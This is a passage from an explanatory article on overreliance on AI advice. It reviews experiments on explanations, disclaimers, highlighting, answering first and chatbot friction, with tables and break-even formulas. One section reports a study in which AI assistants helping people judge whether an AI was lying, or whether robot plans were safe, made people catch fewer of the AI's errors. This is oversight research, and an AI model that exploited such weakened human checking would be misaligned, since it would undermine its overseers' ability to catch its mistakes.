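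| Bonus for each correct maze (1 cent or 50 cents) | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

The results mostly fit the theory. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones, presumably because finding the route was harder while copying the answer was just as easy. Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation.

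The researchers expected highlighting to help in the medium mazes (25 × 25) too, but it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but it shows how easily the theory can explain a result afterwards, since whether or not explanations help, the outcome can be attributed to how much effort checking took.

The last study partly answers this objection by measuring how much people valued an explanation separately from how much they overrelied on the AI. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the point where they valued both options equally. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions. The difference is worth less than 2 cents,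 but it shows that they preferred the explanation that had reduced overreliance more.

The blue route produced the most striking result, but it is the least useful to designers. Only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong answers each, and they accepted none of them. Software that can turn a line blue where it crosses a wall has already found the mistake and could simply reject the answer. Ordinary highlighting is a fairer test because people had to notice the crossing themselves.

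Even then, anyone who followed the line could see every mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues call these explanations "perfect" and warn that real explanations are not. A language model that gets a legal question wrong can write a justification with no obvious flaw, and checking it may require reading the cases. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task is to do by hand, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

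People may also use the effort they save to finish sooner instead of checking. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023) tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. People worked faster with explanations and were often more accurate, but the explanations did not reduce the form of automation bias the study measured, and sometimes increased it.

### When disagreeing takes extra work

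Someone who notices an error still has to act on it, which also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report* cites the experiment with 2,784 people on this point, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results, which are less one-sided.

Participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures and included errors like those language models had made in earlier work. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

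People who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both right and wrong, so they let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for things like age, attitudes to AI and time spent. The extra step seems to have discouraged people from acting on weak doubts, whether or not those doubts were justified.

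If the AI were more accurate, the extra step might even raise accuracy, because more of the objections it discouraged would be mistaken. But the step would probably still let more of the AI's errors through. A designer who cares most about catching those errors could let reviewers flag a figure with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

Some errors were hard to catch no matter how easy they were to reject. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, although every screen included a summary of the rules. Most of the effort in checking for errors like these goes into learning the subject, and making them easier to reject won't reduce that effort.

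Bonuses made no difference here, whereas they reduced overreliance in the mazes. But the amounts were very different. Beck and colleagues offered 75 pence to the most accurate 10% of participants, an average of 7.5 pence per participant for the whole task. The larger maze bonus paid 50 cents for every correct answer. Beck and colleagues also think their participants may already have been doing their best.

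Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. This fits the cost-benefit account, because someone who expects the AI to make mistakes has more reason to check. However, the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may have done better for other reasons.

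### Evidence without a verdict

An AI's answer to a maze contains its own evidence, because the route leads to the exit. In fact-checking, designers can show people the evidence the AI found without telling them what it concluded. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They could research the sentences online, and some also had an AI assistant. For each sentence, the assistant separated the factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used agreement between the runs as a measure of its confidence.

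The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about 60% of them. One group of raters had no help, and nine others each saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The groups averaged about 72 people. The table covers all nine selections, with similar ones combined.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
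|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3%, significantly higher | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict only | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
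| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86%, or 84% with confidence added | Significantly lower, with or without confidence |
| Two opposing arguments with evidence | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. They were also the only form that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences, to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues note that Si and colleagues had already found that, in a more general fact-checking task, people avoided overreliance when they saw retrieved sources.

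The cost-benefit account explains these results well. Finding a relevant passage takes a long time, but reading one takes seconds, so the quotations made checking much faster. Showing a verdict also makes it easy to copy. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together did best when the AI was right, but their accuracy suffered when it was wrong. A list of search results gives no verdict to copy but leaves most of the work to the reader, which may be why it didn't help. The quotations may still hint at the AI's verdict, because the AI chose them.

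*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* objects that software presents a case only for the AI's answer. Showing opposing arguments addressed this objection, but people who saw both arguments did no better than those with no help. The test may not have been fair, because the display had about twice as much text as any other and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters may therefore have stopped reading.

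The benefit of quotations may also be limited to cases where the AI is less confident. Jain and colleagues report that some other forms of help did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. This makes sense because the AI was usually right about those sentences, so copying its verdict would rarely do harm.

The researchers therefore suggest letting the AI's verdict stand when its confidence is above 62% and having people with quotations decide the rest by majority vote. This was right for 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when people worked without help. But the people without help rated sentences in the first round of the study, while many of those with quotations had more practice by the time they did their ratings. In a later round, practiced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so practice may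 explain part of the gain.

In that later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did significantly worse on those sentences than raters who worked alone. Raters had also improved at the task, with their accuracy without help across all the sentences rising from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations may therefore help mainly while people are still learning to find good sources themselves.

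### Withholding part of the explanation

If leaving out the verdict helps, leaving out part of the explanation might help too, because people would have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. The AI always suggested a solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

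People with partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, and people with full explanations accepted fewer still. This suggests that explanations helped in these tasks by making answers easier to check, so removing part of an explanation also removed part of the help. If the main benefit had come from making people fill in the gaps, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones.

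This is consistent with the fact-checking results, because the two studies withheld different things. Jain and colleagues withheld the AI's conclusion but kept the material for judging it, while De Jong and colleagues kept the conclusion and withheld some of that material. The failure of plain search results fits this explanation, since those raters lacked the quotations that would have made checking quick. Together, the results suggest that designers who hide something should hide the conclusion rather than the evidence. But no experiment here has compared the two options directly, and hiding the conclusion is often impossible; a programmer, for example, has to see a function to review it.

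*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) reports that participants in the experiments engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason through the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. De Jong links this to the maze studies, where people also seemed to weigh effort against benefit. Partial explanations may therefore do least for people who find the task hardest, even though these people are the least able to spot an error on their own.

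People with a high need for cognition gained more from the explanations in De Jong and colleagues' experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no similar difference in their hardest mazes. A highlighted route may take so little effort to check that it helps people whether or not they enjoy thinking, but the study could also have missed a modest difference.

### AI assistants as checkers

The most ambitious way to make checking easier is to have an AI do part of it. People who oversee AI systems may have to do this as the output grows longer and harder to judge. Early results were mixed. Jain and colleagues describe work on CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in AI-written code. In that work, the model did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

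*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, led by researchers at Sampura Research with a co-author at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was lying, whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a factual claim was true. Usually three people rated each question, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's answer.

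People working alone answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly, but they often failed on different questions. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time. People could therefore have caught many of Sonnet's errors.

The researchers tried two kinds of assistant. One, based on Sonnet, listed up to three possible answers in random order with a short reason for each. The other, based on Gemini, split the question into smaller parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

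| Outcome | List of possible answers (Sonnet) | Question split into parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Group was right when the AI was wrong | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Group was right overall | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with it | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with it |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but with either assistant people caught far fewer of the AI's errors. With the list of answers, the share of all questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The assistants had made people's mistakes more like the AI's, which made people much less useful as a second opinion.

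Both designs were supposed to prevent this. The list showed people alternatives to the AI's top answer without revealing which answer that was. But when the top answer was wrong and the right one was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% of the time on questions about which chatbot reply a user had preferred. They would have done better by picking at random. Perhaps the model wrote a more convincing reason for its top answer, or perhaps the questions that misled the model also misled people.

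The other assistant was meant to focus people's effort on the parts where the AI was unsure. But on questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so most people were again just reviewing the AI's answers, in smaller pieces.

Results varied widely by topic. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when laws or medical facts justify treating groups differently. On a set of factual questions meant to require a web search, the list of answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Neither assistant could search the web, so people were choosing between answers the AI had not looked up. The assistant in the DeepMind study instead gave people sources and let them draw their own conclusions. Shi and colleagues suggest testing that approach next, along with asking people for their own judgment first.

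The size of the drop in caught errors is uncertain. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. They also judged whether the AI was wrong from answers it gave separately, with access to web search on the search and cultural questions, and those answers may not match what the assistant showed people. Still, the drop was about 15 points with both assistants, and accuracy rose when the AI was right, as expected if people were following its advice.

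One set of questions asked people to judge whether detailed plans for physical AI agents, such as robots, were safe. Without help, they recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the question split into parts, although they became better at approving safe plans.

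## Do the interventions improve judgment or only reduce trust?

If people follow the AI less on every question, overreliance falls because they accept fewer of its mistakes. But they also reject more of its correct answers, and they are no better at telling the two apart. An interface meant to stop errors can also let more of them through. The assistants for judging robot plans seem to have made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

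Following an AI less can do harm by itself. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens on yes-or-no questions when a person can't tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right with probability p and the person follows a share A of its advice, the expected accuracy is:

accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

Someone who follows everything a 70% accurate AI recommends will be right 70% of the time. If a warning makes her reject 30% of its advice at random, her accuracy drops to 58%. With a 90% accurate AI, it drops from 90% to 66%. Yet in both cases she accepts 30% fewer of the AI's errors, so a study that measured only overreliance would count the warning as a success.

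Even a skilled reviewer can override an AI too often. If a 90% accurate AI answers 100 questions and she overrides more than 20 answers, she will do worse than the AI alone, even if she catches all ten mistakes.

### Skill and suspicion

In signal detection theory, how many errors a reviewer catches depends on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong answers from right ones, and her criterion, which is how suspicious an answer has to look before she rejects it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 paper on AI decision support, argues that an interface can shift people's criterion without changing their accuracy, so the usual measures miss the shift.

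The standard formula for sensitivity is:

sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right answers changed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer is only guessing. Of the invented reviewers from earlier, Anna catches 8 of 20 errors and spoils 5 of 80 right answers, while Ben catches 18 errors and spoils 15 right answers. Both leave 17 errors in the final work, but Ben's sensitivity is about 2.2 and Anna's is about 1.3.

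Under the theory's standard assumptions, Ben could reduce the errors in his final work to about 10 just by becoming less suspicious. Anna's criterion is already close to the best one for her, so becoming more or less suspicious would hardly help. She needs an interface that shows her which suggestions are wrong.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that tests of how well people work with AI reward suspicion if they count only caught errors. It recommends including true but surprising statements and counting it as a mistake when people change them.

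### Measuring both kinds of mistake

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can measure their responses to good and bad advice separately. Bo and colleagues used three measures, all limited to cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They counted advice as good if it would improve that answer and bad otherwise.

- **Relative reliance on the AI (RLR)** = good advice followed / all good advice
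- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = bad advice rejected / all bad advice
- **Appropriate reliance ratio** = RLR / (1 − RSR)

Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI 20 times, and its advice is good in 10 of those cases. She follows 7 of the 10 good suggestions, so her RLR is 0.7. She rejects 6 of the 10 bad ones and follows the other 4, so her RSR is 0.6. Her ratio is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, which means she is 1.75 times as likely to follow good advice as bad. A ratio of 1 would mean she follows both equally often.

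The ratio can mislead on its own. If she became so wary that she followed only 2 of the 10 good suggestions and 1 of the bad ones, her ratio would rise to 2, but she would be rejecting 80% of the good advice.

Bo and colleagues adapted these measures from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the original measures leave out cases where the person and the AI are both wrong. On multiple-choice questions, Bo and colleagues instead count rejecting the AI's wrong answer as correct self-reliance, even if the person keeps a wrong answer of her own. They reason that switching would not have helped her, and that she may learn more by working through the problem herself.

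### Three interventions compared

Each of the 400 participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. After answering a question alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one of three changes:

- **Disclaimer:** every answer ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
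- **Highlighting:** tokens with a generation probability below about 61% appeared in pink, and those below about 37% in red.
- **Implied answer:** the AI argued for an LSAT option without naming it, or left out the last step of the jar calculation.

The table shows the LSAT results. Asterisks mark significant differences from plain advice. The last row, calculated from the published figures, shows how much more often people followed good advice than bad.

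| LSAT questions | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR (good advice followed) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RSR (bad advice rejected) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Good advice followed minus bad advice followed | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

Highlighting seems mainly to have reduced trust. People followed bad advice 18 points less often, but they also followed good advice 14 points less often. The highlights marked tokens with low generation probability, and highlighting such tokens had also failed to help programmers find errors in code. The implied answer looks better, since people followed bad advice 19 points less often and good advice only 8 points less often.

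None of the changes in RLR was significant, but people may still have lost useful help. Each condition had only about 200 LSAT answers, split between good and bad advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of 8 or even 14 points.

The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio. This is surprising because it appeared on both right and wrong answers, so it gave no indication of which ones to doubt. If it did improve people's judgment, it must have prompted them to check the advice against the question. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual acceptance without making the advice harder to use. An earlier classroom study they cite also found that disclaimers reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance.

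But the evidence for the disclaimer is weak. The improvement in the ratio had a p-value of .04, and the researchers made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks. If none of the interventions had any effect, we'd still expect one or two results below .05 by chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a sentence that never changes. They suggest varying the wording or showing it only where errors are especially likely.

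The jar questions give the clearest example of a trade-off. When any real move toward the AI's number counted as following it, people given the implied answer followed bad advice 28 percentage points less often (RSR rose from 0.15 to 0.43), but they also followed good advice 24 points less often (RLR fell from 0.91 to 0.67). Both changes were significant. When only moves of more than halfway counted, people given the implied answer followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

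No intervention significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. On the LSAT questions, accuracy across all groups rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. Plain advice was quicker to use than highlighted or implied answers, and people rated it more helpful than any of the three alternatives.

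### Confidence after a wrong decision

People who make a wrong choice about the advice might still catch the mistake if they feel unsure and check again. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. This pattern held across all the groups combined, but the only condition in which it was significant by itself was highlighting, which was intended to show doubt.

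The disclaimer did better on this measure too. Among people who followed the AI on the LSAT questions, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right. On the jar questions, confidence rose significantly more after right decisions than after wrong ones only in the implied-answer condition. That difference disappeared among people who had followed the AI. The researchers suggest that some of those who hadn't followed it knew they were passing up useful advice but didn't want to do the calculation.

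### Whether judgment ever improves

Other experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Explanations can instead increase reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people follow good advice more often but reject bad advice less often.

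Appropriate reliance can also improve through a change in trust alone, because people who follow a usually correct AI more often will score higher even if their judgment is no better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no sign that they affected responses to right and wrong advice differently.

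Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven with positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no effect. They list cognitive forcing among the interventions that helped, although it left overall performance unchanged in the 2021 meal experiment. Whether an intervention counts as a success depends partly on the measure. Ten of the studies checked whether people's final decisions matched right advice and differed from wrong advice. This measure doesn't separate people who recognized an error from those who would have given a different answer anyway.

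Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people classified everyday images with help from an AI that was right 59% of the time. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often, which brought the share of advice they followed closer to the AI's accuracy. But they were worse at choosing which advice to follow, and their final answers were less accurate than those of people who saw the advice immediately.

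*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares people's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker, who always picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, is more likely to be right. It calculates how much of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much comes from following it on the wrong questions. In an earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people did rely on the AI too much, but nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. No real interface could make people match the ideal decision-maker, but the result suggests that lowering trust would have addressed only the smaller problem.

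There is some evidence that an interface can reduce both overreliance and underreliance on AI. In *Beyond Recommender*, an "analyzer" that supported people's decisions without directly recommending an answer reduced both, but only when the AI performed poorly. The highlighted maze routes and the quotations for fact-checkers are also promising, because they gave people a way to test a particular answer.

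### The break-even point

When an intervention makes people reject more bad advice but also more good advice, its value depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the share of disagreements in which the AI's advice is good. For each disagreement, the intervention changes the chance of a correct decision about the advice by:

net change = (1 − a) × gain in RSR − a × loss in RLR

The first part is the benefit of rejecting more bad advice, and the second is the cost of rejecting more good advice. They cancel out when:

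a = gain in RSR / (gain in RSR + loss in RLR)

For highlighting on the LSAT questions, the gain was 0.18 and the loss 0.14, so the break-even point is 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. For the implied answer, it is 0.19 / 0.27, or about 0.70. Above its break-even point, each intervention causes more wrong decisions than it prevents. The disclaimer has no break-even point because both of its scores rose.

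These figures only illustrate the method, because the estimates behind them are imprecise. For example, if highlighting actually lowered RLR by 0.04 instead of 0.14, its break-even point would be 0.82.

A correct decision about the advice also doesn't always lead to a correct answer. Participants' first LSAT answers were mostly wrong, so people who rejected bad advice often kept a wrong answer. If their own answer was right in half of those cases, and the interventions helped equally whether it was right or wrong, the break-even points for final accuracy would be only 0.39 for highlighting and 0.54 for the implied answer.

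The value of a is usually lower than the AI's overall accuracy when people are reasonably good at the task, because many of the AI's correct answers match theirs and never cause a disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten sets of yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time overall but about 62% of the time when it disagreed with the person. The 62% figure lies between the two LSAT break-even points. If the same gains and losses applied, highlighting would cause about 2 more wrong decisions per 100 disagreements, and the implied answer would prevent about 2.

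### What changes as models improve

A more accurate AI is more likely to be right when it disagrees with someone. The next table applies the LSAT gains and losses to AIs of different accuracy, assuming that a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's overall accuracy | AI right when they disagree | Highlighting: change in correct decisions per 100 disagreements | Implied answer: change in correct decisions per 100 disagreements |
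|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | +2.0 | +5.5 |
| 90% | 69% | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| 95% | 83% | −8.4 | −3.3 |
| 99% | 96% | −12.8 | −7.0 |

An intervention that helps people use a mediocre AI could therefore harm their work when a company upgrades the model. The risk is greater if the evidence for the intervention comes from an experiment like Bo and colleagues', in which half the LSAT advice was wrong. The calculation assumes that people respond to a better AI in the same way, which they may not. It also doesn't apply to interventions that help people recognize errors without making them reject good advice.

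In some settings, people already trust the AI too little. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These figures imply that people were right in about 52% of disagreements, but would have been right in 62% if they had always switched. Reducing their trust further would probably have made their decisions worse. In contrast, Bo and colleagues' participants followed good LSAT advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time, perhaps because the questions were hard and the AI explained its answers.

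Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer separately and, when they disagree, letting a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decide. In all ten datasets they analyzed, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 points. But it let more of the AI's errors through. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

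### When an accepted error costs more

The break-even calculation treats following bad advice and rejecting good advice as equally harmful, but they often aren't. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that in health care, designers should guard against overreliance first. A health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas caution is usually safe. Bo and colleagues also note that unchecked errors in medicine or law can cause extreme damage.

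If following bad advice does w times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the break-even point becomes:

a = w × gain in RSR / (w × gain in RSR + loss in RLR)

With w = 5, it rises from 0.56 to 0.87 for highlighting and from 0.70 to 0.92 for the implied answer. Both interventions would then be worth using with the 95% accurate AI in the table. With the 99% accurate AI, following bad advice would have to be about 19 times as harmful to justify highlighting and about 10 times to justify the implied answer.

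Such large weights are reasonable for some tasks. A lawyer who accepts an invented citation may mislead a court, whereas rejecting a genuine one may waste only the time it takes to find another. In other tasks, rejecting good advice can be just as dangerous as accepting bad advice. If a radiologist dismisses a correct warning about a tumor, the patient goes untreated, just as she would if the AI had missed it. Caution is safer only if doubt leads to a safe next step, such as a second opinion or another test. An interface that only lets a doubtful reviewer choose between her own answer and the AI's doesn't provide such a step.

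## What each caught error costs in time

The break-even point weighs one kind of mistake against another, but it leaves out the time an intervention takes. If an intervention slows down every item, the time it takes to catch one more error is:

time per extra error caught = added time per item / (AI's error rate × rise in detection)

In the meal experiment, when the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by 19 percentage points. Suppose a 30-second wait on every item has the same effect.

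| AI's error rate | Items per extra error caught | Waiting per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 10.5 minutes |
| 10% | 53 | 26 minutes |
| 2% | 263 | 2.2 hours |

These figures are only illustrative. The 19 points are an average over the three forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, only one of which made people wait. A 30-second wait also adds less than 30 seconds to the task if people use it for thinking they would have done anyway.

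Whether the time is well spent depends on how much harm a missed error does. Anna, who loses 40 minutes to each one, would gain from the wait at an error rate of 25% or 10%, but not at 2%. A hospital might consider 2.2 hours well spent if it stops a fatal dose. Forcing also seems to have lowered success by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right. At that rate, for each extra error caught, someone using an AI with a 2% error rate would get about 13 more answers wrong where the AI was right.

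### Answering first against the clock

Asking people for a first answer takes a varying amount of time, so researchers have to measure it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people play doctors who prescribe medicines to sick aliens by applying logical rules shown on screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored 1 and the inferior one 0.5.

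In the second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. About half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that turned red after 60 seconds on a puzzle.

| Condition | Time per puzzle | Gave the AI's inferior or wrong answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 86 s | – | 66% |
| No timers, advice at once | 76 s | 41% | 77% |
| No timers, answer first | 79 s | 36% | 79% |
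| Timers, no AI | 44 s | – | 51% |
| Timers, advice at once | 41 s | 59% | 74% |
| Timers, answer first | 55 s | 44% | 76% |

Without timers, answering before seeing the AI's advice made no significant difference to speed or overreliance. People who saw the advice immediately still took 76 seconds, so they were presumably working through the rules themselves. The timers made them hurry, and they copied more of the AI's mistakes. With timers, answering first lowered overreliance by 15 points and added 14 seconds per puzzle.

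Since 40% of the advice was inferior or wrong, that works out to about 4 minutes for each piece of bad advice that people didn't adopt. If only 2% had been bad, the same effect would have taken about 78 minutes for each piece.

Average scores were about the same either way, but people who saw the advice right away got through more puzzles. At these speeds, they would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 22 for people who answered before seeing it. That difference matters much more in an emergency department with a queue than to someone with ten cases and a free afternoon.

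Answering before seeing the AI's output doesn't always take longer. Swaroop and colleagues note that the veterinary radiologists spent about as much time on the task whether they answered first or saw the output from the start. Experts who examine every image anyway may lose little time by recording their opinion before they look at the AI's.

### Advice that takes longer to use

Other interventions take time after the advice appears. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on the question alone. This ratio was nearly twice as high for the implied answer as for plain advice on the jar questions, because people had to finish the calculation themselves. Highlighting fell in between, and still took significantly longer than plain advice. The disclaimer added little time. The order was roughly the same on the LSAT questions.

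The ratios don't convert into minutes per caught error, but they show that extra time didn't guarantee better decisions. The disclaimer was the quickest of the three interventions and the only one that significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, though the evidence for that improvement was weak. An intervention can also save time, as the edit-model highlights seem to have done for programmers.

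With chatbots, an extra step can recur at every turn of the conversation. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction, meaning steps that deliberately make a tool slower or harder to use:

- **Think Multiplier:** the user had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as the request.
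- **User Echo:** the user had to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied.
- **Hold Reveal:** the reply was readable only while the user held down four keys.
- **Timer Lockout:** the reply disappeared after 15 seconds, and the user had to reveal it again.
- **Less is More:** each reply was one sentence long.
- **Elenchus:** the chatbot replied only with questions.

Twenty-four people each wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words: one with each of six kinds of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. A text took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes and Elenchus 2.96, and the other four also added significant time. People reported a higher workload with all six.

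On average, every kind of friction also made the task slower than writing without AI. This is a serious problem for a design meant to prevent AI errors, since writing without AI avoids them entirely. Friction may compare better on longer tasks, because AI can save little time on a 60-word paragraph.

Some of the added time went into getting around the rules rather than into the thinking they were meant to prompt. One participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

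Chen and Gero measured the extra time people spent, but not whether they caught more errors. They also tested how well people remembered what they had written. The average recall score was 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with Elenchus and 0.88 without AI. People who remember a text well may be more likely to notice a mistake in it later, but the study didn't test that.

### Spending the time earlier

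Spending extra time at the start of a task might save time at the end. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. The participants then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

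One group wrote the essay with an ordinary chatbot. A second group used a version called Engage-to-Unlock, which acted as a tutor and wouldn't write text directly until the person's draft contained a position and a supporting claim. A third group had the same restriction, but it ended after a set time regardless of what they had written. That time was copied from someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group.

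| Group | Writing | Checking passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | 43.6 min |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 45.5 min |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 45.4 min |
| Unlocked after a set time | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 47.9 min |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, Engage-to-Unlock added 4.77 minutes to writing and cut 4.80 minutes from checking. Total time was almost the same, though individuals varied enough that the true difference could be more than 4 minutes in either direction.

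Engage-to-Unlock made checking faster, but people didn't catch more errors. They noticed about half of the flawed passages, with no significant difference between the groups. The time saved could matter as much as better checking if people use it to check more.

Su and colleagues suggest that people who first had to develop an argument understood the sources better, and so needed less time to judge the passages. But the people without AI, who had to develop the whole argument themselves, took 21 minutes to check the passages, about as long as the ordinary chatbot group. They had spent less time writing, which may partly explain this.

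The set-time group spent almost 3 minutes longer on the checking than the Engage-to-Unlock group, which suggests that the requirement to think did more than a delay alone would have done. However, the researchers recruited the set-time group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members finished their essays without the chatbot ever unlocking, 14 of them because of a software fault.

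### Friction only where it is likely to pay

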